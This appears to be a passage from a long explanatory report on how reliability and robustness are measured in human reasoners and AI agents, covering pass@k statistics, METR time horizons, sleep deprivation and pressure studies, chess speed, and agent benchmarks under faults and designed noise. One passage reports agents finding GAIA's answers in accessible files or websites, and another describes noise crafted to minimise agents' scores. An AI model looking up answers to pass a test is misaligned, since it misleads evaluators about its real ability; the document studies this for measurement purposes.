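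For repeated attempts at a task, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for the random program UNIFORM, and pass^k is pᵏ.

The examiner works these out for each task and averages them over all the tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can get very different results:

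| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Agent that always solves four fifths of tasks and never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent is better if its answers can be checked, as when a programmer has tests that the code must pass. Otherwise the second may be better, especially if its users can learn which tasks it fails. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people can then do those tasks themselves.

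Real agents fall somewhere between these two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had an even chance on each task in that last group, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 66% of all the tasks and all five times on about 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average accuracy, but those figures would be 97% and 3%.

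A model's rate of repeated success does not determine its accuracy on a single attempt. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If the model failed the remaining questions on every attempt, its accuracy on a single attempt was also 62.5%. If every question was equally hard for it, its accuracy was about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.625.

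Neither consistency nor robustness is a sign of competence. An agent that fails every task on every attempt is perfectly consistent, and gets the top score for consistent outcomes under the formula in Princeton University's *Methodology*. Reliability means being dependable in use. It includes consistency and robustness, and Rabanser and colleagues also include how well a system can predict its own failures and how much harm those failures do.

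### New problems and hostile opponents

A reasoner generalises if it does well on problems it hasn't met before. Kevin, who memorised the right answer for every vase in his test, might still recognise those vases in dim light or in a blurred photograph. His recognition would be robust, but it wouldn't generalise to new vases. Another student might solve any new equation in a quiet room but hardly any next to a building site. That student generalises but isn't robust to noise.

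An examiner can test generalisation by giving new problems under the old conditions, and robustness by giving the old problems under worse conditions. If the problems and conditions both change, the cause of any loss in performance is unclear. Rewording a question is an answer-preserving change, meaning one that leaves the correct answer the same. It tests robustness, even though the exact words are new to the reasoner, as long as the problem itself also stays the same.

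In November 2026, METR published a result from asking models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did better at coding, where a computer can check the result. The article doesn't suggest that they had worse inputs or less time when designing tests. Their skill at checkable work had not carried over to work that needs judgement, which is a limit on generalisation.

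Robustness to ordinary variation also differs from resistance to an opponent. Suppose each question can be worded in 100 ways, and a model answers correctly for 99 of them. Customers who pick a wording at random will get the right answer 99% of the time, but an opponent who knows the one bad wording for each question will get a wrong answer every time.

The customers' experience depends on the model's average accuracy across the wordings, but the opponent can exploit the wording on which it is least accurate. Even an opponent who doesn't know which wording is bad has a 63.4% chance of hitting it in 100 random tries, with repeats allowed. Rabanser and colleagues test only natural variation and accidental faults, so a good score on their tests is no evidence that an agent can withstand attack.

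### How small errors build up

The same multiplication applies to any long task in which every step has to be right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%.

Long tasks magnify small losses of accuracy. Suppose that tiredness lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 98%. On a task with five steps, the chance of getting every step right falls from 95.1% to 90.4%. On a task with 100 steps, it falls from 36.6% to 13.3%. An examiner who used only short tasks might therefore underestimate how much tiredness affects performance on long ones.

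Reasoners that check their work do better than this. One that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes half of its errors will finish 100 steps correctly 60.6% of the time.

If the error rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI that show a smaller drop. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, whereas squaring 46% would give 21%.

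The agents may have corrected some of their mistakes, or the longer tasks may have been of easier kinds. Success varied widely by kind of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

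METR's best-known measurements show how much an estimate of ability depends on the required success rate. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an agent. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. These lengths describe how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent usually works faster.

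GPT-5 had a 50% length of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% length of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has a 50% length of at least sixteen hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% length at four hours.

The longest of these figures are very uncertain. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show its upper limit.

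If GPT-5 made errors at a steady rate, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, or 44 minutes. METR found 25 minutes. GPT-5 solved some tasks every time, some never and others only sometimes, which may explain the difference. If an agent always fails some fairly short tasks, its success rate will fall below 80% at a shorter task length than it would if the agent only slipped occasionally.

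Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than two-minute tasks. The task length at which GPT-5 is estimated to succeed 80% of the time falls inside that range, so a small change in its accuracy could move the estimate by many minutes.

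In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar that doesn't address reliable performance. METR replies that the lengths of task that models complete with 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, and it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a length for 99% success because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For GPT-5, fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two published lengths gives a 99% length of about half a minute, while assuming a constant error rate gives two minutes. METR is right not to publish an estimate that depends so much on the choice of curve.

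Even the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would not measure robustness, because longer tasks are harder but are run under the same favourable conditions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks limit resources, and very few heavily penalise mistakes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

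Naam compares these results with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A loss of robustness may not fully explain the gap between these figures and METR's, because he had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The rest of the gap could come from other bad conditions, unfamiliar kinds of work, or differences in how the organisations estimate human time. METR's testers, for example, are new to each project and probably take longer than an employee would.

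### Redundancy and majority voting

Von Neumann (1952) also asked how unreliable parts can produce reliable results. He addressed the question in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treats error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident from outside.

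One of his basic components is the majority organ, which takes three yes-or-no signals and outputs whichever answer at least two of them give. If each signal is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

This is the calculation that gave 89.6% for the three witnesses to the car's colour. At p = 90% it gives 97.2%. Individually, the three are no more accurate than before, so the improvement over p comes entirely from outvoting errors that they don't share.

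A majority vote among three independent signals is less accurate than a single signal when each signal is wrong more often than right. If each signal is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting can therefore make a reasoner less robust even while it improves accuracy under good conditions. If bad conditions lower each signal's accuracy from 90% to 40%, a single signal loses 50 percentage points, while the majority loses 62, falling from 97.2% to 35.2%.

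Combining several reasoners' answers works better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers may differ. Suppose that three reasoners are each right 40% of the time and no two make the same mistake. Someone who chooses any answer that at least two of them share, and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, will be right 49.6% of the time.

Voting can also stop errors from building up, even if the component that counts the votes makes mistakes. Say that each of its three inputs is wrong with probability e, and that it reverses its own output with probability ε. The output is wrong with probability

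ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

If a majority organ errs 1% of the time and each of its three independent inputs is wrong 1% of the time, its output is wrong 1.03% of the time. Feeding three independent outputs of this kind into another majority organ leaves the error rate at about 1.03%, and so does every later stage. Without voting, the chance that 100 stages with a 1% error rate all work correctly is 36.6%. But if the organs err more than one time in six, repeated voting can't preserve the signal, and the error rate drifts towards 50%.

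To get this protection, each stage needs three independent versions of the stage before it, so ten stages back there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies. Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal and regularly corrects the ones that disagree. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) explain in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* that enough redundancy can bring the chance of error as close to zero as the designer likes. Gács (1986) concludes that reliable computation from unreliable parts must use "massive parallelism", because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

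All these calculations assume that the parts fail independently. Suppose that three reasoners are each right 90% of the time, but a shared weakness makes them all fail on the same 8% of questions, and their other errors are independent. A majority vote then raises accuracy from 90% to only 91.9%, and adding more reasoners with the same weakness could not raise it above 92%.

Repeated answers from one language model can also share errors, which makes majority voting less useful. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 94.2% of the time. If it instead always fails the same fifth of the questions, its accuracy stays at 80% regardless of the number of attempts.

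Whiskey reaches all of a drinker's neurons at once, so a vote among them would not explain why von Neumann could still think after three glasses. McCulloch and his colleague Walter Pitts had already suggested protecting networks in another way, by designing them so that their main functions hardly change when the neurons' thresholds shift a little.

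## Human reasoning under fatigue, pressure and short time

In the invented example, solver A did better than solver B in good conditions, but A's performance fell far more as conditions worsened. If most people followed this pattern, an employer who hired the best reasoners from a test on a quiet morning would be hiring those most likely to fail on a bad night. The test would be enough if the best reasoners also declined least. Psychologists have tested people who were sleep-deprived, anxious or short of time, and whether the best reasoners decline more or less than others depends on the condition.

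### How equal losses can look unequal

Suppose that tiredness lowers everyone's score by five points on a reasoning test with an average rested score of 70. A researcher groups people by their rested scores, which partly reflect luck, such as which questions came up. Suppose also that the test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people. On a second rested test, people who first scored 80 would average 78, and those who first scored 60 would average 62. When tired, the two groups would average 73 and 57, so the high scorers would seem to have lost seven points and the low scorers three.

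Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When everyone truly loses the same amount, people who scored d points above average at baseline will appear to lose (1 − r) × d points more than average, where r is the test's reliability. Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting people on a separate test, or by testing them twice while rested, using the first score to sort them and the second as the baseline.

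A floor effect has a similar result. On a true-or-false test, anyone can score about 50% by guessing, so a person who scores 55% at baseline has only five points to lose, while a person who scores 95% has 45. A ceiling effect can instead hide decline among strong performers, since someone who finds the test far too easy may score 100% both rested and tired.

Whether the better performer loses less to fatigue can also depend on whether we compare differences or ratios. If one person makes two errors when rested and six when tired, and another makes ten and then thirty, both have tripled their errors, but the first has added four and the second has added twenty.

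### Sleep loss

Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined the results of 70 articles on healthy adults who had stayed awake for up to 48 hours. The studies had 1,533 participants in total. Lim and Dinges expressed each loss in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Kind of test | Change in accuracy | Change in speed |
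|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | −0.76 (lapses) | −0.73 |
| Working memory | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| Complex attention | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Short-term memory (recall) | −0.38 | not analysed |
| Processing speed | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Reasoning and acquired knowledge | −0.13 | not analysed |

Simple attention means noticing a signal and responding to it, and a lapse is a missed or very slow response. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.76 standard deviations would move an average person down to about the 22nd percentile of rested people, and a loss of 0.13 would move them to about the 45th. Chance could explain the changes in accuracy on reasoning and processing-speed tasks, but not the other changes.

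The evidence that reasoning holds up after a night without sleep is thin. The reasoning average is based on only 12 results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.02. In one study, 76 people awake for 30 hours did as well as before on Alan Baddeley's test of logical reasoning. In another, 16 people awake for 24 hours did 1.21 standard deviations worse on the same test. The reasoning category also includes vocabulary, which Lim and Dinges would expect to hold up because people retain that kind of knowledge in many states.

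In Baddeley's three-minute test, people judge whether sentences such as "A follows B" correctly describe a pair of letters. Pilcher and colleagues proposed in 2007 that sleepless people do worst on monotonous tasks, because engaging tasks hold their attention. Sleep loss also makes performance decline faster over the course of a task. Tired people may therefore reason best on short puzzles, and a sleepless doctor who could solve one might still miss something in the second hour of reading charts. Lim and Dinges excluded tests of decision-making because the tests differed too much to combine.

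These averages show which abilities sleep loss affects most, but not which people it affects most. To find that out, researchers have to deprive the same people of sleep more than once. Otherwise they can't tell a vulnerable person from one who happened to perform badly that time.

Van Dongen and colleagues (2004) kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart, and tested them every two hours. Participants spent 12 hours a night in bed for the week before two of the sessions and six hours a night for the week before the other. The researchers measured each person's impairment by averaging their test results over the last 24 hours awake.

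They then split the variation in these averages into the variance between people and the variance between the same person's two well-rested sessions. For lapses of attention, the first was 286 and the second 138, so stable differences between people accounted for 286 / (286 + 138), or about 67%, of the total. Across all the tests and self-ratings, this share ranged from 67% to 92%. Sleeping about four hours less a night in the week before the short-sleep session had a much smaller effect, changing each measure by no more than about a third of the standard deviation between people.

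Rested performance predicted some of these differences much better than others. On a test of adding and subtracting, the variance between people fell from 495 to 4 when the researchers adjusted for each person's performance in the first 12 hours awake. The result was similar on a test of learning sequences of responses. For lapses of attention, the variance fell only from 286 to 190, leaving two thirds of it. Two people who are equally alert at ten in the morning can therefore differ greatly and predictably at four the next morning.

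The arithmetic result supports the conclusion that people who were good at sums when rested were mostly still the better ones when tired, which is often what an employer wants to know. It doesn't show that the best reasoners are also the most robust, because Van Dongen's measure of impairment is people's score when tired, not how far it fell from their rested score. Suppose one person solves 100 sums when rested and another solves 80. When tired, they might solve 90 and 70, 85 and 75, or 95 and 65. The better one loses the same amount as the other in the first case, more in the second and less in the third. If everyone followed any one of these patterns, rested scores would predict tired scores perfectly.

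Resistance to sleep loss also depends on what is measured. The tests fell into three groups (self-ratings, tests of mental processing, and the attention test), and people who held up well on one group of tests did not necessarily hold up well on another. An airline that used an arithmetic test to screen pilots for night flights could therefore approve those most likely to stop monitoring their instruments.

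Van Dongen's sample of twenty-one people was small, and he dropped two of them from the attention results because they kept pressing the button too early. But later experiments also found stable differences between people. Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, tested 23 adults on occasions an average of 444 days apart, and stable differences accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation. *Trait-like vulnerability to total and partial sleep loss* (2012) compared 63 hours without sleep with a week of three-hour nights. Each person responded similarly to both, and stable differences accounted for 68% of the variation in mathematical processing.

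There is some evidence that people whose attention is steadier when rested are less impaired by sleep loss. *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation associates with instability in behavior* (2014) linked poor attention during sleep deprivation to unsteadiness that was already present beforehand. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* found that differences between rested people explained some of the variation in their attention when tired, but not all of it. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because counting lapses makes someone who goes from one to four look much more robust than someone who goes from five to twenty, even though both counts quadruple.

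### Pressure

The best-known evidence that strong performers lose the most under pressure comes from mathematics. In *When High-Powered People Fail*, Beilock and Carr (2005) measured students' working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and then gave them problems in modular arithmetic. For example, "43 ≡ 27 (mod 4)" is true because the difference between the first two numbers, 16, divides exactly by 4. Problems with small numbers are easy, while larger numbers that require borrowing put a heavy load on working memory.

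According to a press report quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Smart People Choke Under Pressure*, students first took a 24-problem test without pressure, and those with more working memory did substantially better. All the students then took the test again after hearing that a better score would win their team a cash reward and that mathematics professors would evaluate them. The scores of the students with more working memory fell to the level of the others' scores, which did not change. Beilock and Carr found this drop only on the problems that demanded the most working memory.

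Beilock attributes poor performance under pressure to a loss of working memory. She told Live Science, for its article *Smart People Choke Under Pressure*, that pressure makes people worry in words, and that these worries take up the working memory they need for the problem.

Beilock and DeCaro (2007) asked students how they had solved modular arithmetic problems. Without pressure, students with more working memory tended to work through every step, while those with less relied more on shortcuts, such as answering "true" whenever all the numbers are even. This shortcut gives the right answer for 34 ≡ 18 (mod 4), because the difference, 16, is divisible by 4, but the wrong one for 52 ≡ 18 (mod 4), because the difference, 34, is not. Under pressure, the students with more working memory also turned to shortcuts and became less accurate. In a second experiment, where the simpler strategy was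 the best one, students with more working memory did very well under pressure.

A shortcut limits how far performance can fall. If it needs hardly any working memory, people who already use it do almost as well under pressure. In that sense, the students with low working memory were robust because they had no better method that pressure could disrupt.

Students with less working memory may sometimes lose more under pressure than students with more. In an invented example, one student has six units of working memory, another has four, and worry takes up two. On a problem that needs five units, only the first student can use the full method, and only without pressure, so pressure harms the first student's performance but not the second's. On a problem that needs three units, both can use the method without pressure, but only the first can still use it under pressure. An examiner could therefore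 make either student appear more robust by choosing harder or easier problems.

Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation for Beilock and Carr's result, because they sorted students by separate memory tests, not by their first arithmetic scores. Practice should have raised the second score, so it can't explain a fall either. Boredom might explain it, but it would have to affect only the students with more working memory.

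Gimmig, Huguet and colleagues (2006), in *Choking under pressure and working memory capacity*, also found that only people with high working memory did worse under pressure, this time on a test of fluid intelligence, which requires solving unfamiliar problems. They question whether high-pressure tests are a good way to tell people with more working memory from people with less. *The Psychologist* describes a later experiment in which people did sums while trying to remember letters. High stakes again harmed the performance only of people with high working memory, and within that group only those with poor control of their attention did worse.

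That last result changes the advice an examiner should take from the original experiment. Students with high working memory have an advantage to lose under pressure, and attentional control predicts which of them will lose it. The high-memory students in 2005 fell only to the others' level, a milder pattern than solver A's fall to well below solver B. Someone choosing between the two groups of students would therefore have had no reason to prefer the low-memory group, even under pressure.

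### Deadlines and belief bias

People often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. An example of such an argument is "All birds lay eggs. Ducks lay eggs. Therefore ducks are birds." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that crocodiles are birds. In experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

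Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave people arguments of this kind with either ten seconds to respond or no special time limit. The deadline led to substantially fewer logically correct answers and substantially more belief bias. They took this as support for dual-process theory, which holds that people have fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones. In the usual version of the theory, people quickly reach an answer based on belief and may correct it through logical reasoning if they have time.

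Guessing can't easily explain the increase in belief bias. If people ran out of time and answered half the questions at random, the 1983 figures of 71% for believable conclusions and 10% for unbelievable ones would become 60.5% and 30%. The gap would shrink from 61 points to 30.5, but belief had a larger effect under the deadline.

This experiment compared conditions rather than kinds of people. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), summarising earlier work, note that belief bias is weaker in people with high cognitive ability who are disposed to think critically. That doesn't mean a deadline impairs their reasoning less. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided people into three groups by how logically they answered. The least logical group, which was also the most biased by belief, responded rapidly. A ten-second limit makes no difference to people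 who already answer in five seconds. If logical reasoners take longer, the same deadline is harsher for them.

De Neys (2006) came closer to testing whose reasoning suffers most under degraded conditions. He had people with different amounts of working memory do a reasoning task alongside a second task, which left less attention for the first. The second task made them worse at arguments in which belief and logic conflicted. It affected everyone to a similar degree, so people with more working memory still did better on these arguments than people with less.

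One possible reason is that good reasoners don't always need the extra time. In two-response experiments, people first answer each problem within a few seconds, often while also remembering a pattern of dots. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer. Experimenters can see whether someone who ends up right was right from the start or corrected a mistake.

Bago and De Neys (2017) found that when people's final answer was correct, their first answer was often correct too. If people reasoned logically only after giving a first answer, most correct final answers would have replaced wrong first ones. Some of the correct first answers must have been lucky, since a guess between "valid" and "invalid" is right half the time. Even if all the first answers had been guesses, about half of the correct final answers would have followed a correct first one. But people gave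 their correct first answers quickly and with high confidence, which we would not expect of guesses.

Thompson (2018) also disputes the idea that judgements based on belief are always fast and those based on logic always slow, since people can base quick judgements on either. Researchers disagree about whether the mistakes people make when they are tired, under pressure or short of time show that they are irrational.

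Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that cognitive capacity had a correlation of 0.42 with giving a correct first answer, but only 0.13 with correcting a wrong one. People with more capacity did better mainly because their first answers were more often correct, so they keep much of their advantage under a deadline. They still lose some of it, because they were also slightly better at correcting their mistakes when they had time to deliberate.

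These results apply to short problems with a familiar trap. Nobody can get a long proof right by instinct in three seconds, so a deadline that barely affects the most able mathematicians on a short argument could make them do much worse on a proof.

### Fast and slow chess

Chess players compete seriously at very different speeds, and they have ratings based on thousands of results. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analysed three samples of blitz chess tournaments, in which each game lasted only five minutes. Players had less than 5% of the normal time, which left little chance to search through possible moves and replies. Their blitz results still accounted for up to 81% of the variance in their ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.9, so the players who were good at normal speed were mostly also good at high speed.

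Burns also predicted that faster play would narrow the differences between players, but less so among the strongest, and the data supported both predictions. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) studied games at various speeds on an internet chess server, along with world championship matches. They found that differences in skill predicted the winner less well as time limits became shorter, and concluded that slow thinking is at least as important to strong players as to weak ones. The two studies are compatible on the main point, because players can stay in nearly the same order while the gaps between them narrow.

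The gap between strong and weak players can narrow at high speed even if speed makes both blunder equally often, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that strong players are more fragile. Suppose a strong player scores 80% against a weaker one at normal speed. At high speed, a blunder decides 30% of games, and each player is equally likely to make it. The strong player now scores 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

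ez4u (2011), a contributor to a discussion forum for the board game go, makes a related point about the 2007 study in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*. Blunders increase in blitz, ez4u writes, but weaker players blunder often anyway, so the increase matters more to stronger players. This is another floor effect, because later blunders don't change the result of a game that a weak player has already lost by move 20.

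Game results are also limited because both players are usually short of time, and ratings would not change if every player got worse by the same amount. Simultaneous exhibitions avoid this problem because one player hurries from board to board while the opponents have longer to think. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* found that Garry Kasparov's playing strength was only slightly lower against about half a dozen grandmasters at once than in ordinary tournaments. The drop was about 100 rating points, and a player would expect to score about 64% against someone rated 100 points lower. That is a slight drop compared with the gap between Kasparov and ordinary players, but at the time it would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth.

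Researchers can also judge each chess move against perfect play. Computers have solved positions with only a few pieces left, so any move that gives up a win or a draw is an error. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses 24.6 million decisions from an internet server, where many games allowed three minutes per player, and 880,000 from grandmaster games. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than either the player's skill or the time available.

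Players choose how long to think about each move, and a sensible player spends more time on hard positions. Longer thought could therefore seem to go with more errors even when it prevents them, which complicates any comparison of hurried and unhurried moves. To find out whether strong or weak players benefit more from extra seconds, a researcher has to compare their moves in equally difficult positions.

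### Typical and maximum performance

These experiments differ from ordinary work because most of the participants knew they were being tested and were trying to do well. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) distinguished maximum performance, how well people do when they are trying their hardest, from typical performance, how well they do from day to day. A test measures maximum performance if people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort.

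One study compared the typical and maximum speeds of more than a thousand supermarket cashiers. Typical speed came from electronic checkout records of ordinary shifts, and maximum speed came from a timed test with a standard set of groceries. The correlation between the two was 0.14 for new employees and 0.32 for experienced ones, so the test explained about 2% of the variance in everyday speed among new cashiers and 10% among experienced ones. A manager who hired the fastest cashiers on the test would have got a workforce only slightly faster than average.

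In a meta-analysis of later studies, Beus and Whitman (2012) estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at about 0.42, after correcting for measurement error. They also found that general mental ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. This makes sense if people at full effort differ mainly in ability, while on an ordinary day they also differ in how hard they try.

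These correlations show that people rank differently in maximum and typical performance, but not that the best performers slacken most. With a correlation of 0.42, people who are one standard deviation above average at their maximum will be, on average, only 0.42 standard deviations above average in typical performance, even if effort has nothing to do with ability. Likewise, people who are one standard deviation above average on an ordinary day will be, on average, only 0.42 above average at their maximum. To find out who slackens most, a researcher would have to compare each cashier's items per minute in the two settings, with similar groceries and equally talkative customers.

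A typical day is not quite a degraded condition in the way a sleepless night is, because nothing stops the cashier from working faster. The studies also differ on the effect of being watched. Sackett and his colleagues assume that cashiers do their best when they know someone is watching, whereas in Beilock and Carr's study, the professors watching the students were part of the pressure that made them do worse. The tasks may explain the difference, since scanning groceries is a practised routine that needs little working memory, while subtracting two-digit numbers in one's head needs a lot. An examiner who assumes that high stakes always reveal what people can do will probably underrate some of the most able people on the hardest problems.

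## Machine reasoning under altered inputs, faults and small budgets

Researchers can give a language model the same problem hundreds of times without tiring it or giving it practice. This avoids some difficulties of testing people and lets researchers change one condition while keeping the rest fixed. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on which condition they change.

### Faults and rewordings

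Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. They counted GPT-5.2 three times because they ran it at three levels of reasoning. The conference version covers 15 models.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The experimenters used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

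They ran every task five times under normal conditions. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, so that "I want to cancel my subscription" might become "please end my plan". In other runs they made tools fail with probability 0.2, or changed the names and formats that the tools used. A robustness score is the accuracy under the changed condition divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1.

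Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but their scores for paraphrases varied widely. The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives results for 15 agents. Their median scores are 1.00 for faults, 0.96 for format changes and 0.87 for paraphrases. The paraphrase scores range from 0.76 to 0.96.

A broken tool does less harm than a reworded request, possibly because a broken tool usually produces an error message and the agent can try again. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, an agent that tries up to three times will succeed 99.2% of the time. An agent that misreads a reworded request gets no error message, so it has no reason to try again.

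The agent with the best paraphrase score on the tracker, 0.96, has a normal accuracy of only 50.3%. Another has a paraphrase score of 0.84 and a normal accuracy of 74.6%. Multiplying each agent's two figures suggests that the first would solve about 48% of reworded tasks and the second about 63%, though these estimates are rough because the tracker combines two benchmarks. The second agent is less robust but is still the better choice for a company whose customers word their requests in many ways.

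The fault scores may also be high because the faults were mild. Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only some of the changes an agent will meet in practice. They used one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results) per benchmark, and another might have handled faults differently. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points.

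Princeton later found that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers in a file they could open or on websites they could visit. An agent that looks up the answer will be right however the task is worded, so these leaks can make it seem both more competent and more robust than it is. The researchers closed the leaks and added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Robustness makes up only a third of the overall reliability score, and most agents' scores for handling faults were already near the maximum.

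### Noise designed to mislead

Agents withstand random faults better than noise designed to do harm. *AgentNoiseBench* used a language model to write the noise, and repeatedly revised that model's instructions to minimize the score of a strong agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while keeping every task solvable. It then used the same instructions to generate noise for 24 models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%.

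Noise from tools did more damage than noise from users. The researchers suggest that a model can often infer the meaning of a badly worded request from its knowledge of language, but it can't infer the contents of a database if the tool returns nothing or something false. Noise also did the most harm in the middle of a task. The researchers think this is because agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left by the end.

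Outright tool failures were the most harmful kind of tool noise, which seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues. The two studies may have simulated different failures. Retrying helps if a tool fails at random one time in five, but not if the tool keeps failing and the agent has to find another way.

*AgentNoiseBench* also concluded that reasoning models were usually less robust than others. But its results allow a fairer comparison, because they include eight models tested both with and without written reasoning, or in closely matched versions. The table shows their success rates with tool noise on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and the share of the original success rate that each kept.

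| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 → 0.48 (68%) | 0.73 → 0.57 (78%) |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.74 → 0.48 (65%) | 0.75 → 0.56 (75%) |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.62 → 0.42 (68%) | 0.70 → 0.49 (70%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.65 → 0.41 (63%) | 0.69 → 0.46 (67%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 → 0.34 (60%) | 0.87 → 0.56 (64%) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.51 → 0.31 (61%) | 0.63 → 0.40 (63%) |
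| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 → 0.37 (63%) | 0.60 → 0.37 (62%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 → 0.31 (55%) | 0.58 → 0.31 (53%) |

Six of the eight pairs kept a larger share with reasoning, and none had a lower success rate in the noisy condition. With user noise on the same benchmark, the pairs split evenly. Many of the differences are no bigger than the variation between runs, so the results don't prove that reasoning protects an agent, though they give an engineer little reason to turn it off. o3 kept the largest share under tool noise on this benchmark, 81%, even though it was the researchers' example of an agent to design the noise against.

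### Altered arithmetic problems

Many tests of altered wording derive from GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and used these to generate new versions. In one variant, they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. An invented example is "Maya buys 12 apples and 9 pears, four of them slightly bruised. How many pieces of fruit does she buy?" The answer is 21, but a solver that tries to use every number might subtract the four. Adding one such clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and many people took the results as evidence that language models don't really reason.

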